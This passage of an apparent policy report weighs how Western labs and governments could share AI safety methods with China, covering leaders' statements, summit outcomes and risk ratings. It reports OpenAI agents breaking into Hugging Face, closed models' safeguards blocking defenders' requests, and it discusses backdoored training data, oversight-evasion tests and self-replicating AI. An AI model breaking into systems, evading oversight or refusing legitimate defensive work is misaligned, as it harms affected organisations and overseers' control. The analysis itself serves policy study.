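Yoshua Bengio supports the more limited sharing of safeguards and open-source tools that the London statement asked for. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September he told the UN Security Council the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Meeting that goal requires proof that a model is under control. If scientists can invent good enough ways of checking, a Chinese company could give Americans that proof without either side learning how the other trains its models.

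### Amodei's conditions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports talks and some agreed rules with China, as long as the United States keeps its lead. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in January 2025, he responded with an essay on export controls. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that people new to the subject had misunderstood R1 and that its low cost continued a long trend.

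Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, supports "international AI safety dialogue with AI experts in China, when possible". It says such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate them. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach if Washington tightens chip controls and stops unauthorised distillation. Anthropic also complains that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year, but its main remedy is the larger lead, and it does not offer to help those labs with their tests.

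In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Under his plan, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, and companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

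The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises what the co-founder wants from China. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Later, the US and China might agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that build their successors. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because nobody could easily check that everyone had stopped.

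Amodei has asked for a rule that both countries must test their models, which is different from an exchange of test methods. Under that rule, China could design its own tests, and Anthropic would not have to show anyone how it measures a model's knowledge of pathogens. Amodei repeated the idea of starting small at the Security Council on 23 September, and added a global alert system as a later step.

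Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describes the American goal as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It comes closest to offering techniques when Amodei writes that Anthropic has always expected other companies to adopt its safety methods "once published". Chinese companies can do this too, as DeepSeek did when it used Constitutional AI. But publication is open to everyone, involves no help, and leaves Anthropic free to decide what to hold back.

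Waiting for a larger lead has two problems. First, Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, but he expects the lead to create room for negotiation over three to five years. His narrow agreements would therefore have to come while the lead was still small, when he thinks talks are least promising. Second, a very large lead could remove Washington's own reason to bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead breaks its promises because it worries too little about losing.

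In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions, and he backs three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports. But he thinks that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Chinese companies that copied it would still be unsafe.

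### Clark, Altman and Hassabis

Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, has moved from emphasising tests to emphasising controls. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, where the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi also spoke, Clark urged governments to develop reliable ways of testing what AI systems can do, a subject rivals could work on together. In June 2025, Clark (2025) asked the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party to strengthen controls on computing power and restrict exports of "certain model weights". A month earlier, the Trump administration had said it would drop its predecessor's rule on weights. Clark's two positions are compatible, since a government can restrict exports of weights and still compare tests with rivals, but his 2025 audience was much more interested in the restrictions.

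Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his emphasis more than once. In June 2023 he told an AI conference in Beijing by video that alignment needed the best minds in the world, including Chinese researchers. A year later he argued in the Washington Post that a US-led coalition had to keep authoritarian governments from dominating AI.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he sounded more cooperative again. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". At the Security Council he asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Without naming China, OpenAI also called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities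 and threats.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman has also said alignment techniques must stay ahead of what models can do. He was speaking about the industry in general, so taken literally his statement would apply to Chinese models too. However, he has not proposed that OpenAI give its techniques to anyone in China.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has been less specific. He has suggested international institutions for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections. If China belonged to it, a laboratory like CERN would involve far more sharing than anything Amodei proposes. Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's plan in September 2026, as Alberto notes in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

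### Companies that turn Chinese customers away

The companies have been much stricter about customers than their leaders have sounded in speeches. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Until then, Chinese developers had often reached it through workarounds.

Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, went further in September 2025 and barred any company more than half owned by firms based there, wherever it operated. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models. Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic executive who had helped to lead the American side in the first official AI talks with China in 2024, told a Senate committee that no other leading AI company had such a rule (Chhabra, 2025).

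Anthropic's ban is compatible with support for dialogue, because experts can discuss loss of control without using Claude. But the ban makes some safety work harder. A safety team at Alibaba can't legally buy access to Claude to study how it refuses requests, while the resellers' customers described in the distillation complaints kept using it. Anthropic could exempt recognised safety researchers, but it would have to decide who qualifies.

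### Washington, from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round of talks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

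Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments signed nothing on the subject, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump was less keen in public. On 24 September, just before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Xi then stood beside him and said that AI must always stay under human control.

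The White House announced the results late the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits the two countries to talks but not to any technical work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

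Bessent went further on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected an exchange of best practices on testing and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. No other American official seems to have come closer to supporting an exchange of methods. But "best practices" could mean a summary of what a testing agency does or a working set of test questions, and the officials who run the dialogue deal mainly with trade and finance.

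Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the military AI agreement Bessent described. Trump's tone had changed since September. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But he ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese account, as reported in the press, mentions an exchange of test methods.

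The day after the summit, Bessent also gave a reason for not helping Chinese developers. He said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which are "dangerous", and that the best defence is for American labs to stay ahead. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If Chinese models were the main source of attacks, that would also be a reason to make them safer. But Washington can keep American labs ahead by itself, while making Chinese models safer would depend on Chinese companies.

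Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the trade truce seem likely to wait for that meeting. Nobody has announced an AI agreement for it.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When some members of his party objected, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak answered that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Britain was willing to discuss AI risks with China but kept cooperation on testing to its allies.

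The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with Britain and the European Union among its members, did not include China. In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed, saying the text did not cover national security enough. Britain's AI Security Institute now learns about Chinese models mainly by downloading them and running its own tests. The tests show British officials how dangerous the models are, but do little for the developers unless they read the results.

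The European Union has discussed AI with China as part of a wider dialogue on digital policy, and in September 2023 European Commissioner Věra Jourová explained the planned AI Act to officials in Beijing. The act applies to Chinese developers even without an exchange between the two sides, because any company that offers one of the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the company is based. The EU has published a code of practice that explains how to do this. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025.

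The European approach comes closest to addressing the lack of incentives that seems to explain much of the Chinese companies' poor performance. DeepSeek has a reason to learn how to test its models if it would otherwise lose European customers. However, the law is harder to apply when a European company downloads a model and runs it itself, and companies that earn little in Europe may not care.

### Beijing's account

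China supports talks on AI safety but opposes slowing AI development. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objected to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. At the Shenzhen meeting he called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper. The same article also criticises the American chip rules issued three days earlier.

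The newspaper was much harsher about Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes it as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. Alberto also says that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase may be a commentator's, since it is much sharper than Xi's tone at the White House less than two weeks later.

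The complaint about technological barriers is fair, because Amodei combines pacing AI development with tighter chip controls. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". A Chinese official who accepted a slowdown on those terms would be agreeing to stay behind. The complaint about exclusion is weaker, since the plan asks for coordination with China and Amodei suggested a global standards body.

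In July 2026, Beijing also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it as a way of sharing AI with developing countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". For these governments, sharing mostly means access to capable models and chips, so a Western offer limited to refusal training would give them very little of what they want.

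### What each has said and done

| Speaker | Date | Goes as far as | Terms | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | July 2025 | Sharing techniques | Only methods for keeping AI benevolent | Signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 |
| Bengio | April and September 2026 | Sharing best practice and open tools | Control that others can verify | Co-founded IDAIS |
| Amodei | September and November 2026 | Agreed rules, including tests before release | Tight chip controls and a larger American lead | Anthropic banned majority Chinese-owned customers |
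| Clark | June 2025 | Controls on chips and some weights | Testing was his theme in 2023 | Testified to Congress |
| Altman | September 2026 | Shared incident reports | None stated | OpenAI blocked China in 2024 and published its account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Hassabis | September 2026 | Support for Amodei's plan | Few details on China | No exchange with China known |
| US government | November 2026 | Exchanging best practice on tests | The United States must stay ahead | Agreed the dialogue and incident channel, and tightened chip rules |
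| Britain | November 2023 | Talks | Tests with allies only | Invited China to Bletchley Park |
| European Union | Since 2023 | Talks, and the same rules for every developer | Applies to models offered in Europe | Passed the AI Act |
| China | November 2026 | Coordination on safety risks | No slowdown and fewer technology barriers | Agreed the dialogue and channel, and founded its own organisation |

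### Has anyone handed over an unpublished technique?

No Western lab or government is publicly known to have given a Chinese developer an unpublished alignment technique. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and they may compare testing practices. The labs have proposed rules and reports, but their known actions towards Chinese companies have mostly restricted access.

Private sharing could have gone unnoticed. An engineer may have told a Chinese friend at a conference when to stop a training run, and neither would have a reason to announce it. Deliberate help from a company would be harder to hide, because lawyers would have to check the recipient against the Entity List and managers would have to approve it. A company that helped openly would also have reason to publicize it in Geneva or at the Security Council, and no company has done so.

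One reason is that both governments think they are in a race. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The labs also have a commercial reason, because a good safety method helps sell a model and the company that receives it may be a competitor within months.

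Safety knowledge has still reached Chinese developers through published work. A Chinese engineer who builds sandboxes can read OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack as easily as an American can.

Practical help has also gone from China to the West. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company during the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The staff instead used an open Chinese model to fend off OpenAI's agents.

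## Which methods could be shared at least risk, and how?

No Western lab has publicly given a Chinese developer an unpublished technique, so people who favour sharing have to estimate the risks without a precedent. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt. They examined four areas of AI safety and judged two of them less risky, though neither of those involves training a model to behave.

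### Four risks in four areas

Their four risks are:

- Faster progress everywhere. Safety research might improve what the best models can do, or make companies readier to use them. A country that wanted a new ability for itself alone would lose by sharing the work.
- A gain for the rival. The country that is behind might learn more from the project than the leader does, or put the knowledge and equipment to other uses.
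- Exposure of other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- Openings for harm. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared resources.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The checker learns little beyond what the developer has already stated. A precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. However, an inspector in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a rival that helps design the checks could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to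 find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, and writing one doesn't require access to the other side's models. Their main weakness is that governments and companies have used standards bodies to advance their own interests.

Shared infrastructure, meaning software and computers, is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster bought for safety experiments could also be used to train a model to hack. On a shared system, however, each side has a better chance of noticing what the other is doing.

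Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but testers need tricks to get a model's best performance, and the same tricks can make a product better. The instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions. A test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

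| Area | Progress everywhere | Gain for the rival | Other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

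Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the other two. Their ratings are judgements, and the differences are small. Verification is rated half a step better than evaluations in three columns and the same in the fourth, and nothing in the table is rated worse than moderate. The areas are also broad, so some parts of the riskier ones look fairly safe, such as general software for running tests, or tests of the programs that monitor a model for misuse.

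Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperating in each area, and this omission matters more than any single rating. Verification, for example, carries little risk, but they describe methods for proving how a language model will behave as severely underdeveloped, so there isn't much to share at present.

### The same risks applied to alignment methods

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate RLHF or any other way of training a model to behave. The next table applies their four risks to six things a Western lab could offer. The ratings are this report's own and assume that the lab shares unpublished material. They include "high", a level that none of the original four areas reached.

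| What the lab shares | Progress everywhere | Gain for the rival | Other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-training recipes | Moderate | High | Minimal | Moderate |
| Refusal data | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal, but high for weapons | Moderate |
| Interpretability tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal for loss of control, high for weapons | Moderate |
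| Safety frameworks | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Incident reports | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Recipes have the highest rating for helping a rival because preference fine-tuning adds so much to a model's usefulness, as shown in the earlier ranking by capability gain. They contain nothing about weapons or power grids, but the recipient could use them to train a model to censor. Once a lab has published a recipe, most of these ratings fall to almost nothing because the rival already has it.

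The risk of sharing refusal data depends on what the data contain. A rival would learn very little from examples about harassment or self-harm. Data about weapons are much more dangerous, especially if each refusal comes with the harmful answer that the model should avoid, because the data set would then contain the instructions. The recipient also takes a risk, because a supplier could plant examples that train the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and a spot check of a large data set would probably miss them.

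Interpretability tools would be fairly safe to share, since each side could run them on its own models and keep the results to itself. Their risk ratings reflect the small chance that they lead to a more efficient model design and the possibility of a backdoor in software that reads a model's internals.

Incident reports do little to advance AI, but they may describe a weakness that a hospital hasn't repaired yet or show what an unreleased model can do. Labs would remove most of this risk by waiting for the repair and leaving out the raw logs, though they can't delay a warning about an attack in progress.

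Guest and Williams add some technical subjects that they think would contribute little to a rival's abilities. These include training models not to seek power, detecting when a system starts to behave dangerously, and multi-agent safety, which means keeping AI systems safe when they interact. They point to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets, when fairly simple trading programs caused harm by reacting to one another. Multi-agent safety looks more urgent since OpenAI's agents used a message board to organise their break-in at Hugging Face. Guest and Williams still expect many technical safety insights to help a rival at least somewhat.

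### Sharing one evaluation, piece by piece

Some parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation are much riskier to share than others. Suppose a Western lab tests whether its models would help an untrained person with dangerous biological work. It could tell a Chinese developer that the test exists, what result would cause alarm, how it scores the test, or what the questions are.

Guest and Williams warn that the fact that a lab is testing a model can reveal a new ability, and that a sudden increase in precautions could too. A lab can avoid this by publishing a fixed list of dangers and testing every model for all of them, so that the fact that it runs a test reveals nothing about any particular model. Chinese developers would learn little from the list except which dangers to look for.

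The threshold is the result at which the lab would take extra precautions or hold back a release. Singapore AISI's 2026 research priorities list carefully defined risk thresholds as the first example of what companies and governments may want to share even with competitors. A developer who hasn't seen the questions can't interpret a threshold such as "twenty correct answers out of a hundred". A threshold such as "an untrained person with the model does as well as a specialist without it" can apply to any test, and it reveals nothing about how to reach it.

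The scoring method covers how many attempts the model gets, whether partial success counts, who judges the answers and what the lab compares them with. A lab might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, set both groups the same harmless substitute task, and treat the difference in their results as the model's contribution. Chinese developers seem to lack this kind of know-how, and sharing it would reveal almost nothing about pathogens. Sharing is riskier when software does the scoring, because a developer can then train a model on the score. Human judges are too slow and expensive for that to work well.

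Techniques for getting a model's best performance are harder to classify. A Chinese developer that lacks them may run tests that make a dangerous model look safe, but the same techniques may also help it get a better model. A lab could reasonably share the techniques that other developers already use and withhold the new ones.

The questions are the worst part to share, since they show what experts regard as the difficult steps. Sharing them also spoils the test, because a developer that trains on them, even by accident, will get scores that mean little. It may be possible to use the questions without revealing them if one side puts its questions into a sealed computing environment, the other puts in its model, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues report early prototypes that keep test data private. Both sides would have to trust the sealed environment, so this is also a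 problem for verification research.

The risk also depends on what the test measures. Sheehan mentions tests of whether a model can discover pathogens together with tests of whether it can evade human control, but the second kind is much easier to share because it requires no knowledge of biology. Guest and Williams include the technical details of tests for evading oversight among their lower-risk topics. A developer could use such a test to train a model to evade oversight, but few companies want a product that escapes their control.

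### RAND's caution and Sheehan's parallel tracks

RAND would avoid most of these decisions by keeping to non-technical subjects. It suggests comparing risk management frameworks, such as those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The two sides could also discuss red lines, how to run a safety institute, and "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given ability. RAND thinks the United States might gain more from such talks than from technical ones, since China has experience of requiring incident reports. It also sees some value in meetings that only restate points of agreement, because the participants get to know each other.

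Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer whatever the other does. He thinks the most important decisions will be made inside each country, but his approach also includes technical talks. In his view, the talks would improve each side's ability to make AI safe and show each side what precautions the other takes. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival is neglecting safety in order to win.

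The two sides would warn each other about new threats and share good ways of testing for them. RAND would start with something close to Sheehan's fallback, a more general discussion of testing.

RAND's distinction between technical and non-technical subjects seems too simple. A red line on biological weapons is a non-technical subject, but an expert who insists on it may reveal what a lab has seen in its models. The design of a volunteer study is technical but reveals much less. But RAND's rule is easier to follow, which helps if the participants are diplomats who couldn't tell a harmless detail from a valuable one.

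### Five routes

Open publication suits anything a lab would be content for every developer in the world to have. It requires no trust and no meetings where someone might reveal too much, and it largely avoids the export rules. It also gives Chinese developers no advantage over other readers, although the lab gives up its own advantage. It works well for general accounts of refusal training, lists of dangers, thresholds and reports on past failures. It is a bad way to share test questions about weapons, because a lab can't withdraw them once they are public.

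Releasing software gives recipients working code, but it also exposes them to risk because they may be running a rival's program on unreleased models. A lab can reduce the risk to both sides by releasing the program that runs a test without the test questions. A Chinese company could then inspect the code and add its own questions. Labs could share interpretability tools in the same way.

A government channel is the best route for urgent warnings and for information that neither side wants to publish. War on the Rocks (2026), an American outlet on defence and strategy, describes the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, but such measures can still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, which the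 United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They agreed in 1987 to set up centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 extended these to computer-related crises. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

The AI channel has basic problems to solve first. Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks the channel will need technical staff and its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff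 the channel or what would follow an alert. A common definition of an AI incident, one of the protocols Bucknall and colleagues recommend, would be a sensible first step.

A third country can bring together people whose governments distrust each other. The exchange in Singapore in May 2026 produced research priorities with contributions from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They took part as individuals, which let them agree on a text without committing their employers. The text compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but cooperate on safety information and standards. The exchange also produced a report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report draws on the practices of leading developers and sets out principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

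Singapore could also host the sealed test environment, since each side might trust a third party's computers more than its rival's. American export rules would still apply there. A text that more than 100 people from 13 countries can accept is unlikely to contain anyone's best unpublished idea.

Direct help between labs would transfer the most, including the kind of tacit knowledge that complex nuclear safety technology depended on. It is probably the riskiest of the five routes, and the law may forbid it if the recipient is on the Entity List. One form of direct help would give away much less. Most leading Chinese developers publish model weights, so an American team can download a model, find an attack that gets past its safeguards, and privately tell the developer before publishing anything. Software companies often handle security flaws this way. The warning would reveal something about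 the team's skill at attacking models, but nothing about how its employer trains its own. The developer would still have to act on the warning, and DeepSeek had not fixed one published weakness by the time it released V4 Pro.

### Do the safest things do the least good?

Safety frameworks have the best ratings in both tables, but sharing them would probably achieve very little. The leading Western ones are already public, yet Z.ai had still not published its own by July 2026. Another meeting about frameworks would be safe partly because participants would learn little from it. Guest and Williams acknowledge the general problem that discussing in detail techniques that make AI more useful might both prevent accidents and help a rival, but they leave others to weigh the two. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess benefits either, so neither study can show that the safest exchanges are worth having.

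The danger of sharing a method depends on what else the recipient could do with it, and the benefit depends on what the recipient lacks. The scoring method for a biological test does well on both counts, as do filters that remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. The Singapore document describes careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out of a model after release, so it could protect Chinese open-weight models in a way that refusal training can't. Because filtering makes a model know less, a rival would gain little from the method. A plain list of the banned terms could guide someone looking for dangerous knowledge, so a lab would do better to share a trained program that recognises dangerous text.

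The same contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. If they are right, leaving secret methods out of an exchange does less harm than the objection suggests, because a company that ignores published methods would probably ignore secret ones too.

The objection is strongest for methods that nobody has discovered yet. For example, a reliable way to keep very capable agents within their instructions might be both the most useful method to share and the one armies wanted most, so a Western lab that shared only low-risk material would withhold it. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could share a similar kind of technique, one that reliably stops AI from copying and improving itself without approval, if this lowered the risk for the whole world and revealed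 no sensitive information. Sheehan admits that his modest approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

How a lab should share such a method would depend on how complicated it was. If an engineer could explain it in a few pages, the lab could publish it, much as an American official described the coded lock in a speech. If the method took months to adjust to each model, the lab would need Chinese engineers whom its staff already knew and could work with. Its staff could meet them through earlier exchanges about scoring methods and past accidents.
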